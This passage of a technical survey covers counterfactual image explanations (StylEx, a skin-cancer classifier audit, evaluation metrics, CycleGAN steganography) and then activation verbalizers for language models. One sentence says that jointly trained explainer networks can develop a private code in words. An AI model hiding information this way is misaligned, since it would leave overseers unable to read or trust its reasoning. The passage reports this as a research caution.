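| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For faces, nearly all of the improvement comes from the search, and including the classifier in training adds less than 1 percentage point. Including it makes a large difference for leaves and retinas, where the classes differ in small details. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten attributes were not enough, and it took 40 to change 94 per cent of the predictions.

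These percentages show that changing the attributes is enough to change predictions on generated pictures. The classifier may still rely mainly on other features in ordinary photographs, since a search for effective changes may find ones that rarely occur in real pictures. The researchers also warn that a change in the classifier's output doesn't mean the correct label would change.

They then tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw two animations of one attribute and had to pick which of two further animations showed the same one, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. With StylEx, participants were right in 96 per cent of cases for perceived gender, 98 per cent for perceived age, 93 per cent for cats and dogs, and 92 per cent for leaves. With the coordinates chosen by Wu and colleagues' method, they were right in 78, 85, 65 and 91 per cent of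 cases, respectively. Recognition is not enough, however, because people can recognise attributes that have little effect on the classifier. The ten leaf attributes from Wu and colleagues' method changed only 14.6 per cent of the leaf predictions.

### Directions and scores for a whole dataset

One can also look for a single change that shifts a classifier's prediction for every picture. Salahuddin and colleagues describe an early version of this method by Schutte and colleagues, who fitted a logistic regression to predict the classifier's output from a picture's latent code in StyleGAN2. Moving any picture's code along the regression's weights raises or lowers the prediction. Schutte and colleagues applied this to X-rays of arthritic knees and microscope images of lymph nodes.

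Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, use a single picture to find a direction that changes a classifier's prediction. Instead of a GAN, they use a diffusion autoencoder, whose encoder summarises the main content of a picture in a code of typically 512 numbers. They perturb this code at random, decode the results, and record the classifier's score and the perceptual distance from the original picture. They then train a small network to predict both from the code. The network's gradient gives the main direction, and its second derivatives give others that should affect different attributes. For a new picture, they only need to find how far to move along a direction. The method needs no access to the classifier's internals, and Sobieski and Biecek report that directions found from one picture change predictions across a dataset. However, one direction can combine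 several attributes, so people still have to work out which part of the change matters.

Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, start from named attributes and give each one two scores. Let $A$ be an attribute that is present ($a$) or absent ($\hat a$), and let the classifier's output be positive ($y$) or negative ($\hat y$):

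$$\text{NEC} = P(\hat y_{A \leftarrow \hat a} \mid a, y) \qquad \text{SUF} = P(y_{A \leftarrow a} \mid \hat a, \hat y)$$

*Necessity* is the probability that removing the attribute from a positive picture makes the output negative. *Sufficiency* is the probability that adding it to a negative picture makes the output positive. Suppose a classifier outputs "water bird" whenever a picture shows water or webbed feet. Adding water always produces that label, so the sufficiency of water is 1. If webbed feet are visible in 70 per cent of the pictures that contain water, removing the water changes the output for only the other 30 per cent, so its necessity is 0.3.

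Alipour and colleagues scored six attributes for a classifier that labels celebrity faces as attractive, using 200 generated faces. Faces were most likely to gain the label when they were given heavy make-up or made to look younger, and most likely to lose it when they were given baldness or a moustache. They concede that their method doesn't separate the attributes well, so a score for baldness may include the effect of other changes to the face. The method also scores only attributes from a fixed list of labels.

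### An audit of skin-cancer classifiers

A medical classifier may rely on something nobody expects, so a fixed list would be a poor start for auditing one. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a preprint from May 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues had dermatologists describe generated images in their own words. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

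The preprint covers five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two came from phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic model, ModelDerm 2018 is an earlier version of a model approved for use in Europe, and SIIM-ISIC is a smaller copy of a competition winner. None performed satisfactorily on the only test set known to be new to all five.

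For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, which magnifies the skin, and another on 889 ordinary clinical photographs. They adapted Progressive Exaggeration to reduce its tendency to draw features that the classifier ignores. In their version, the discriminator compares generated images with all real images, not only those with the same prediction.

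The generator made two versions of each original image, one that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. Because both versions were generated, flaws common to both don't look like part of the explanation. Two dermatologists first rejected images with visible defects. The researchers then kept 100 dermatoscope images and 92 clinical ones that had passed for all five classifiers, which gives 960 pairs. Each dermatologist recorded which image in a pair looked more malignant and what differed, without knowing which image or classifier was which. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so the whole task would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

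Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier. It was normally associated with malignant predictions, as dermatologists would expect, but on dermatoscope images, which ModelDerm had not trained on, that classifier associated it with benign predictions. The classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion. Hair was usually associated with benign predictions in dermatoscope images, and a pinker background had opposite effects on different classifiers. In clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was consistently associated with malignant predictions, most often for SIIM-ISIC, which had trained only on light skin.

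How often an attribute appears is only a rough guide to its importance. People may overlook a small change that moves the prediction a lot, and some attributes may be easier for the generator to draw than others. An attribute may also differ within a pair without mattering to the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues argue that their training method rules this out, but they acknowledge that a generator may change skin tone and lighting together.

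The dermatologists' judgement of which image looked more malignant agreed best with Scanoma, although other classifiers were more accurate. A classifier that responds to the same features as an expert is therefore not necessarily the most accurate.

### Other medical uses

Google researchers later applied StylEx to medical images in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023). They studied eight tasks on photographs of the outer eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. Some were tasks clinicians don't perform from such images, such as recognising smokers from their retinas. The researchers ranked attributes by the share of images in which changing the attribute shifted the prediction by more than 0.15.

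Many of the attributes were familiar signs of disease, including types of cataract and an enlarged heart. Others came from how the images were made or from the patients' habits. Underexposed X-rays were more likely to be classified as abnormal, and eye make-up affected the prediction of low haemoglobin. Women have lower haemoglobin on average and probably wore more make-up. The researchers also found differences between men's and women's retinas that they had not seen described before.

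They treat these findings as hypotheses, because the method was not designed to establish causes. Changing the make-up in an image can show that the classifier responds to make-up, but it doesn't provide information about the patient's blood. A newly discovered difference in the retina still has to be confirmed on real photographs.

### Drawing the input that a neuron prefers

An older method uses a generator to study a single neuron. It looks for the picture that activates the neuron most strongly, a technique known as *feature visualisation*. Optimising the pixels directly tends to produce unnatural patterns, for the same reason that it produces adversarial examples. In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, optimised the latent code of a generator instead:

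$$\max_z\; a(G(z)) - \lambda \lVert z \rVert$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation, and the second term keeps the code from growing too large. The search works like that of Liu and colleagues, but uses the neuron's activation in place of the classifier's prediction. The generator was a decoder trained with a GAN loss to rebuild photographs from a classifier's activations.

The pictures were far more realistic than those from earlier methods. The same generator also worked well for networks trained on other datasets, and somewhat well for networks with other architectures. These results are evidence that the neuron influences what appears, but much of the realism comes from the generator. Suppose a neuron in the water-bird classifier responds only to patches of blue. A generator trained on photographs might draw a lake with reeds and a far shore, and a reader might call the neuron a "lake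 neuron". A plain blue square would activate the neuron about as strongly as the lake picture, which would show that the label is wrong.

A more general weakness of feature visualisation is that we can know which input maximises a function and still know little about its values elsewhere, whether or not we used a GAN to find that input. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) built networks whose feature visualisations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks processed natural images. It also found that unmanipulated networks process feature visualisations very differently from natural images, and proved that the method can reliably explain only a very small class of functions. Images from a GAN are closer to photographs, so a network may process them more like natural images, but this has to be checked for each network. The paper suggests building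 networks with a structure that makes visualisations more reliable.

### Naming the attribute

StylEx returns a coordinate number and a set of altered pictures, and a neuron's preferred input is also only a picture, so a person has to decide what they show. In a second study of StylEx, new participants watched four animations of one attribute and described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier. All the descriptions had a word in common for all but one of the StylEx attributes, compared with fewer than half of the attributes found by Wu and colleagues' method. The researchers chose faces, cats and dogs for this test because people have similar words for them.

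Specialist images are harder to describe. DeGrave and colleagues let the dermatologists enter free text for the first 100 pairs, then grouped similar terms, such as "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines", into one attribute. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose from this list or add to it. This made the answers easier to count, although a list may also draw attention to what is already on it. Lang and colleagues had one ophthalmologist identify the visual signal in the eye images and one radiologist identify it in the X-rays. A wider panel then discussed why the signal might help the classifier. Because only one specialist named the signals in each type of image, we can't tell how often a second would have chosen a different name.

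The name chosen for a finding can change what someone does about it. One person may describe pinker skin as inflammation, which could be medically relevant, and another as a colour cast from the camera. DeGrave and colleagues tested the second reading by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images. DeepDerm gave pinker images more benign predictions and Scanoma gave them more malignant ones, as in the generated pairs. This confirms that colour balance alone can affect the predictions. The researchers could not test most other attributes this way, because no reliable tool could, for example, add an irregular pigment network without altering anything else.

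Another test is to measure the named feature and see how well it predicts the label. Salahuddin and colleagues describe a study by Narayanaswamy and colleagues, who used a CycleGAN to find regions of the retina associated with swelling from diabetes. A simple linear classifier trained on features from those regions did about as well as neural networks. The features therefore carry enough information for the task, but the original network may not have used them in the same way.

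DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluators could record only the attributes they noticed and could describe, so patterns specific to a classifier may be missing from the results.

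## Checking generated images and recognising the ones that mislead

A misleading counterfactual image can look as convincing as a faithful one. The edit may leave the prediction unchanged, or change it through a pattern too faint to see. The image may also show features that the generator learned from its training data but the classifier ignores. Each failure needs its own check, because passing one check does not rule out the other failures.

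### Counting the predictions that change

The *flip rate* is the share of edited images that the classifier assigns to the intended class. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) defines it as

$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[C(x'_i) = c'_i\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $x'_i$ is the edited version of image $i$, and $c'_i$ is its target class. The bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The formula in Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, counts any change of class. The two definitions agree when there are only two classes. With ten digits, an attempt to turn a 9 into a 4 that produces a 0 counts as a success only under the second.

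Researchers often compute all other scores only on the images whose predictions flipped, so a method can score well even if it rarely flips a prediction. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, the diffusion method ACE flipped only 3.4 per cent of the predictions on a synthetic dataset. On those images, it scored 100 per cent for robustness and 99.5 per cent for changing few features.

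A flipped prediction is informative only if the edit caused it. As with decoded neighbours, encoding and decoding an image can change the prediction without any edit, so one should also encode and decode each image unedited and classify the result.

Suppose a researcher edits 200 images and the prediction changes for 180 of them (90 per cent). The decoder's unedited copies also change the prediction for 30 of those 180, but for none of the other images. That leaves 170 images on which the edit could be tested, and it changed the prediction for 150 of them (88 per cent). The rate is almost the same, but one in six of the apparent successes was uninformative because the decoder had changed the prediction without the edit. Anyone who looked at those 30 images would have wrongly attributed the change to the visible edit.

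The size of this problem depends on the generator. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to find the code from which a diffusion model can redraw an image. The first runs the denoising process backwards and loses some fine detail. The second also stores the noise needed at every step, so decoding without an edit returns the original exactly. Searching for a GAN's latent code, as PIECE does, gives only an approximate copy, so the check matters more there.

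### Scores for distance and realism

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested whether the usual scores distinguish good counterfactual images from bad ones, using images from three methods. A *pixel search* adjusts the pixels by gradient descent and mostly makes faint changes, like those in adversarial examples. A *guided search* also uses an autoencoder, but its images were usually no better. The third method uses an *invertible network*, which works as a classifier in one direction and a generator in the other, and it makes larger changes that people can recognise. A useful score should therefore favour the invertible network. The test evaluates only the scores, because the invertible network explains its own predictions and the two searches explain those of a different classifier.

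The simplest score is a distance between the original $x$ and the counterfactual $x'$:

$$\text{EN} = \lVert x - x' \rVert_1 + \lVert x - x' \rVert_2$$

Two scores for realism use autoencoders. Let $A_t$ be an autoencoder trained only on the target class, $A_o$ one trained only on the original class, and $A$ one trained on all classes. With a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero, the scores are

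$$\text{IM1} = \frac{\lVert x' - A_t(x') \rVert^2}{\lVert x' - A_o(x') \rVert^2 + \epsilon} \qquad \text{IM2} = \frac{\lVert A_t(x') - A(x') \rVert^2}{\lVert x' \rVert_1 + \epsilon}$$

IM1 is low when the target-class autoencoder copies the image better than the original-class one does. IM2 is low when the target-class autoencoder and the general one produce similar copies.

The most common realism score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes a set of real images and a set of counterfactuals through a trained network and compares the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of the resulting activations:

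$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2}\right)$$

The table gives the results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and celebrity faces (CelebA-HQ). Lower is better in every row except the last, which shows how often a second classifier agreed with the first about the counterfactual.

| Score | Digits, pixel search | Digits, guided search | Digits, invertible network | Faces, pixel search | Faces, guided search | Faces, invertible network |
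|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN | 16.1 | 42.8 | 99.2 | 147 | 344 | 684 |
| IM1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| IM2 × 100 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| FID | 50.2 | 308.4 | 90.7 | 205.6 | 484.1 | 98.4 |
| Second classifier agrees | 73.4% | 37.7% | 93.1% | 82.8% | 32.8% | 89.9% |

The pixel search has the best distance on both datasets. In one example with a target of 9, a picture that still looked like the original 7 had about a tenth of the distance of one that looked like a 9. Distance is worth comparing only between methods that already make visible, realistic changes.

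IM1 and IM2 rank the methods sensibly on digits. On faces, all three methods have nearly the same values, and the small differences favour the pixel search. IM2 can also give a good score to an image that contains very little. An almost black picture scored better than a legible 8, and Hvilshøj and colleagues found that darkening an image generally lowers, and so improves, its score.

IM2 also depends on how the pixel values are scaled. When the researchers changed the range from [−0.5, 0.5] to [0, 1] and retrained the autoencoders, the invertible network's score on the same digits rose from 0.17 to 1.47. Comparing that 1.47 with the guided search's score of 0.53, which was measured on the first range, would reverse the ranking of the two methods. IM2 scores from two earlier papers differ by about a factor of ten, and the researchers think different ranges partly explain this.

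FID wrongly favoured the pixel search on digits but ranked the invertible network first on faces. It compares whole sets of images and ignores which counterfactual belongs to which original, so a generator that returned random realistic faces could score well. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* points out that counterfactuals share most of their pixels with the originals, which can also make their FID scores too favourable. A variant called split FID divides both sets in two and compares only halves that contain no matching pairs. Sevellec and colleagues compute FID twice, once against real images of the target class to measure realism and once against the source class to measure how close the results stay to the originals.

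Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend reporting a realism score alongside a score that uses other classifiers. Even a trustworthy realism score would measure only how the image looks. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* argues that a poor-quality image that reveals the feature a classifier uses is more useful than a good image that doesn't.

### Plausibility, size of change and effect on the prediction

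In *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2022) measured how far a counterfactual can satisfy several aims at once. They rated plausibility with a GAN's discriminator and quantified change intensity by the size of the change to the generator's input. They call how strongly the edit shifts the classifier's output its *adversarial power*.

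For each image, a genetic algorithm evaluated 5,000 edits and kept up to 100 on the *Pareto front*. An edit is on the front if the algorithm found no other edit that was at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. The researchers did this with six GANs, each paired with a different classifier.

The conflict was clearest in the attempt to turn a crab into pyjamas, where no edit was both clearly plausible and powerful. The plausible images still had crab legs and only took on the colours of pyjamas, while the less plausible ones had the right colours but no recognisable shape. When the aim was to make the classifier label a man's portrait as a woman, small edits with a large effect were generally implausible. Large edits always had a considerable effect, so the size of an edit and its power conflicted less with each other than either did with plausibility.

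A front with many points does not guarantee varied explanations. The eight solutions shown for a man's shoe, out of 100, differed in little but colour. Edits meant to make a cathedral look like an office mostly whitened the sky and had similar effects on the classifier.

Del Ser and colleagues picked one image at random for each experiment, so these six case studies can't show how much plausibility one usually has to give up for a stronger effect. Their plausibility measure also comes from the discriminator, which can miss unrealistic details. Someone using a GAN would do better to look at several edits of the same image, because a single edit reflects one particular balance between the aims.

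### Asking a second classifier

Faint adversarial patterns often work only on the network they were made for. A second classifier, or *oracle*, trained separately for the same task, can therefore be used to check a counterfactual. The *oracle score* is the share of counterfactuals to which both classifiers give the same label. The invertible network ranked first on this score for digits and faces, as the table shows.

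*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* trains a second classifier to imitate the one being explained, starting from different random weights. The *non-adversarial rate* is the share of generated images flipping the original classifier's prediction that also flip the imitation's. On an ordinary smile classifier, the diffusion method DiME flipped every prediction, with a non-adversarial rate of 91 per cent. The researchers then trained another smile classifier on pictures in which a copyright tag in the corner correlated with smiling. DiME still flipped 88.5 per cent of this classifier's predictions, but its non-adversarial rate fell to 12.4 per cent, so only about 11 per cent of all attempts changed both networks' predictions.

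The same paper proposes a method, SCE, that scored 100 per cent on this classifier. SCE searches using the gradients of a smoothed imitation of the classifier, so a test that uses another imitation is likely to favour SCE.

*Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) adapts the test to networks that predict a number instead of a class. It trains a second network with the same architecture and measures the average gap between the two networks' predictions for each counterfactual.

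In the worked example, suppose the second classifier agrees on 120 of the 180 flipped images, or 67 per cent. Those 180 include the 30 that flipped without an edit. Among the 150 informative images, the second classifier agreed on 90 (60 per cent) if it agreed on all 30 of the others, and on 120 (80 per cent) if it agreed on none of them. The agreement rate for the informative images could be anywhere in that range, so it is better to remove the 30 before making the comparison.

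The remaining images can be faithful even if the two classifiers disagree on them. Suppose the first classifier recognises water birds by the water, and the second, trained on more varied photographs, recognises them by the beak. An edit that replaces the lake with trees will change the first classifier's prediction but not the second's. The image correctly explains the first classifier, and the two disagree because the first relies on a shortcut. To tell this case from an adversarial pattern, one can make the visible change by hand in real photographs. If pasting ducks into forests also changes the first classifier's predictions, the explanation was right.

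Agreement from a second classifier does not prove that an image is faithful. On faces, the second classifier agreed with 82.8 per cent of the pixel search's unrealistic images, because some adversarial patterns fool several networks. Agreement also depends on how the second classifier was trained. On the same digit images from the pixel search, it was 73 per cent with a classifier trained on one range of pixel values and 48 per cent with a classifier trained on the other.

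### Information hidden in faint patterns

A GAN can learn to produce invisible patterns during training. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator, $G$, turned photographs into maps, and the other, $F$, turned maps back into photographs. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey in the generated map, yet $F$ put the dots back in exactly the right places.

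A map leaves out the colour of roofs and the position of trees, so many photographs correspond to the same map. The cycle-consistency loss nevertheless requires $F$ to recover the particular photograph. The two generators met this demand by storing the missing details in tiny variations of brightness, which became visible when the researchers strengthened the contrast. To measure how much $F$ relied on them, they added random noise $n$ to the maps and computed how much the recovered photograph changed:

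$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(G(x) + n) - F(G(x)) \rVert_1$$

Adding noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice in the map, raised $V$ almost to its maximum. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied slowly across the picture had little effect, so most of the information was in the fine pattern and not in the visible streets and buildings.

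Chu and colleagues could also make $F$ produce almost any chosen photograph by adding a faint signal to an unrelated map. They compare this to an adversarial attack in which both networks cooperate, because the required signal weakened during training.

This weakens the case for cycle consistency in explainers such as GANterfactual. If the first generator can record the ribs' original position in a faint pattern, it can move the ribs and still achieve a low cycle loss. A low loss therefore doesn't confirm that the visible anatomy is unchanged. Checking that requires comparing the images directly, for example with a separate network that outlines the ribs. Networks trained together to explain language models can develop a similar private code in words.

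A faint pattern, rather than the visible edit, may also change the classifier's prediction. A simple precaution is to save each counterfactual as a JPEG or add slight noise, then classify it again. If the prediction flips back, the visible edit was probably not enough to change it. The original images should go through the same test, since some classifiers change their predictions whenever an image loses quality.

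### Explainers that ignore the classifier

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test, originally for heatmaps, of whether an explanation depends on the classifier at all. The test is to replace the classifier's trained weights with random ones, repeat the whole procedure and compare the explanations. A classifier with random weights contains no information about pneumonia, so if the explainer still makes healthy lungs cloudy when the target prediction is pneumonia, the cloudiness comes from the explainer's training data.

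If the explanations come from searching the latent space of a ready-made GAN, it is enough to repeat the search with a random classifier. A generator trained for a particular classifier has to be retrained from scratch with the random one, or it will repeat what it learned from the original. This training may fail, because a random classifier can give nearly the same output for every image. A less drastic test is to compare two trained classifiers known to rely on different features, as Singla and colleagues did with their biased and balanced smile classifiers.

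Some explainers would fail the test by design. Zia, Nisar and Murtaza (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks*, deliberately leave the classifier out. They argue that a classifier may need only the most conspicuous sign of a disease, while a doctor wants to see all of them. Their method first uses a CycleGAN to turn a diseased scan $x^+$ into a healthy counterpart $x^-$. A second GAN then learns a map $M$ of the differences, such that

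$$x^- = x^+ + M(x^+)$$

The map may help a doctor find diseased tissue, but it doesn't explain any classifier's decision, because replacing a classifier's weights wouldn't change any of the images.

A moderate flip rate would not reveal the problem. The plain CycleGAN that Mertes and colleagues used for comparison changed more than a third of their classifier's predictions, only because it and the classifier had learned from similar X-rays.

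Passing the test shows only that the images depend on the classifier in some way. They may still contain a lot that the classifier does not use.

### Features added to match the training data

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed that training a GAN to match real images can make it add tumours to brain scans or remove them. They trained networks to convert one type of MRI scan (Flair) into another (T1), which should change the contrast of the tissue and leave any tumour where it is.

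The researchers used simulated scans, which come with a correct T1 version for every Flair image. Half the Flair scans in the CycleGAN's training data contained tumours. The researchers varied the share of T1 scans with tumours from 0 to 100 per cent in 11 steps, and trained a new network at each step. They then converted 300 unseen scans, 53 per cent of which contained tumours, and used a separate classifier to check the results for tumours.

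The more tumours there were in the T1 training scans, the more the CycleGAN's converted scans contained. The network removed tumours when all the T1 training scans were healthy and added them to healthy brains when all the scans had tumours. The exact counts are uncertain because they come from a classifier that was only 80 per cent accurate, but the change is also visible in the images. Tumours sometimes shrank or grew even in scans that the classifier labelled correctly at every step.

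Cohen and colleagues repeated the experiment with two networks trained on matched pairs of scans. A conditional GAN, whose discriminator also receives the original scan, produced steadier tumour counts, although its pixel errors still varied with the training data. A network trained only to minimise the pixel error was the most consistent, but it failed on scans with tumours when its training data contained none. Cohen and colleagues advise against using translated images for diagnosis without proper tools to verify them.

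A counterfactual generator meant to add signs of disease may also add other features that differ between the healthy and diseased training images. Suppose 10 per cent of healthy X-rays and 50 per cent of pneumonia X-rays show a breathing tube. If the generator added only cloudiness, 10 per cent of its pneumonia images would show tubes, and the discriminator could use the missing tubes to help tell generated images from real ones. Training therefore encourages the generator to draw tubes in about 40 more of every 100 images, even if the classifier being explained ignores them. Cycle consistency does little to prevent this, because the generator that turns pneumonia images back into healthy ones can learn to remove the added tubes, perhaps by using a faint pattern that the first generator leaves to mark them.

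One can check for this by counting how often a feature appears in the originals, the generated images and the real images of the target class. If tubes are much more common after the edit, one can then retrain the generator on two sets with equal shares of tubes. If the tubes disappear from the edits and the flip rate stays the same, the classifier did not need them.

### Attributes that change together

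Balancing the data works only for features that somebody has labelled. Hvilshøj and colleagues propose a score that at least shows which of the labelled attributes an edit has changed. They train a separate classifier $o_l$ for each attribute $l$ and compare its predictions before and after the edit:

$$\text{LVS}_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_{\text{JS}}\bigl[o_l(x_i)\,\|\,o_l(x'_i)\bigr]$$

Here $d_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two predictions are identical. For a classifier that detects make-up, the invertible network's edits had high scores for make-up, lipstick and attractiveness, and low scores for smiling and high cheekbones. Lipstick and make-up changed together, so the result can't show whether the classifier relies on lipstick, which would require changing lipstick alone.

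Bender and colleagues designed DiDAE to make such separate edits. They illustrate the problem with a classifier for blond hair, trained on faces in which blond people are often female and wearing heavy make-up. Methods that find a single direction for each classifier move the image straight towards the decision boundary, which changes hair colour and gender together.

DiDAE encodes the image with a foundation model, a large network trained for general use, and describes the resulting vector $z$ as a combination of directions $v_k$. Ideally each direction stands for one attribute, and its coefficient $c_k$ gives the attribute's strength. An edit changes one coefficient to a new value $c'_k$,

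$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\,v_k$$

and a diffusion model turns $z'$ into an image. The new value is the highest or lowest that occurs for this coefficient in a set of real images, so the edit is strong enough to see but stays within the usual range.

When the researchers rank attributes by their importance to a classifier, they accept a flip only if the classifier changes its prediction for the finished image and re-encoding that image shows that the intended coefficient moved in the requested direction. The re-encoding test catches images in which the decoder failed to apply the edit. It does not check whether other coefficients also moved, which would be a useful addition.

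One classifier distinguished railway freight cars from passenger cars. A direction automatically labelled "tracks" produced 40 verified flips. The edited images showed that this direction stood for a central view along a track receding into the distance, rather than for rails in general.

Changing one attribute at a time can also miss features that substitute for each other, like the water and webbed feet in the earlier example. Bender and colleagues also edit pairs of directions, because moving along a single direction often can't change the prediction without leaving that direction's usual range. The portrait study by Del Ser and colleagues gives a similar reason to test combinations. The edits that turned "man" into "woman" often added blonde hair, glasses or a smile. Glasses alone were more common among the men in the training data, but people with all three attributes were mostly women.

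### Planting a shortcut

For most classifiers, nobody knows which features a correct explanation should show. A researcher can get around this by training a classifier on data with a deliberate shortcut, then checking whether the explainer finds it. Hvilshøj and colleagues used FakeMNIST, in which every handwritten digit has a random label encoded by a few pixels in the top left corner, so the digit's shape is irrelevant. The invertible network flipped every prediction by changing the corner and left the digits alone, while the pixel search and the guided search also altered the digits.

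It is important to confirm first that the classifier uses the planted feature, for example by changing the corner pixels by hand. Otherwise, an explainer could be penalised for correctly showing that the classifier had learned something else.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* planted shortcuts in several datasets. In the Square images, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness correlates with the square's, so the classifier learns to use the background. In Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue, all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

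The *dominant rate* measures whether the counterfactuals change the feature that dominates the classifier's predictions. It divides the share of counterfactuals in which this feature changes by the share of cases in which it really dominates, so 100 per cent is ideal. The *gain* measures whether the images help to repair the classifier. A simulated user who knows the right answers corrects the labels of the counterfactuals, and the researchers retrain the classifier on them:

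$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{error before}}$$

The accuracy is measured on test images without the shortcut. If it rises from 60 to 80 per cent, the gain is 50 per cent, because the error rate halves from 40 to 20 per cent. The table gives all figures in per cent.

| Method | Square, flip rate | Square, dominant rate | Square, gain | Camelyon17, flip rate | Camelyon17, dominant rate | Camelyon17, gain |
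|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| DiME | 31.9 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 93.0 | 2.1 | −3.8 |
| FastDiME | 24.0 | 7.4 | −3.3 | 77.5 | 64.5 | 16.3 |
| SCE | 100.0 | 103.9 | 93.4 | 53.0 | 64.8 | 22.0 |

On Camelyon17, DiME had the highest flip rate but the lowest dominant rate, and retraining on its images made the classifier slightly worse. SCE had the lowest flip rate and the highest gain. Choosing a method by flip rate alone would therefore have meant choosing the least useful one.

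These figures depend heavily on the set-up. In the 2026 benchmark by Bender and colleagues, DiME's gain on Square was 69.1 per cent. ACE averaged 38.8 per cent over four runs with a standard deviation of 38.8, so it could have looked useless or good in a single run. SCE again had the highest gain, at 90.6 per cent, compared with 77.0 per cent for DiDAE. However, SCE took 50 seconds to produce one image, while DiDAE produced about 48 images a second.

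Bender and colleagues trust gain more than the other scores because they measure it on real images that the explainer has not seen. They warn that an edit with no visible meaning can do well on the other scores if it fools all the networks used to compute them. However, gain is an optimistic measure because it relies on a simulated user, and a real person might not recognise what had changed.

A planted shortcut is most informative when it resembles the one a researcher is worried about. A copyright tag always appears in the same corner, so an explainer that finds it may still miss a slight difference in staining between two hospitals. The generator must also be able to draw the shortcut, and it may be unable to if its training images never contained it. Bender and colleagues planted a water jet in pictures of fireboats by selecting training images using one of the directions that DiDAE later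 searches. This guarantees that DiDAE has a direction matching the water jet, but it may not have one for a shortcut in someone else's classifier.

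## Turning a language model's activations into text

A decoder for an image classifier returns a picture, but a description in words is more useful for a language model. In a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), an *activation verbalizer* turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and an *activation reconstructor* is trained to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training needs no labeled activations because it only compares each activation with its reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the method in May 2026.

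An older tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, writes an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Šekrst and Geld explain that its training does not require these directions to be readable. A person or another model therefore has to label each one afterwards, usually by looking for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. An NLA uses English instead of the dictionary, so people can read its output directly.

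### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

An NLA uses three copies of the same language model. The first is the model under study, which stays frozen. The researcher runs it on a text and records its activation $h$ at one layer and one token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters.

The second copy becomes the verbalizer. A language model receives its input as a sequence of vectors called embeddings, one for each token. The verbalizer's prompt is a request for four or five snippets of text describing a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. The program multiplies the activation by a constant and substitutes it for the placeholder's embedding. The verbalizer then writes its explanation one token at a time. The rest of the prompt is always the same, so the verbalizer gets information about the original text only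 from the activation. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can write different explanations for the same activation.

The third copy becomes the reconstructor. It keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$, and reads the explanation inside a short prompt that presents it as a text to be summarised. Let $a(z)$ be its activation at the last token of this prompt when the explanation is $z$. The reconstruction is

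$$\hat h = W a(z) + b$$

where training determines the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. Šekrst and Geld explain why this last step is necessary. The vector $a(z)$ is the state of a model that has just read a prompt containing a description, while $h$ comes from a model in the middle of the original text. The two lie in different regions of the same space, and the map carries one region onto the other.

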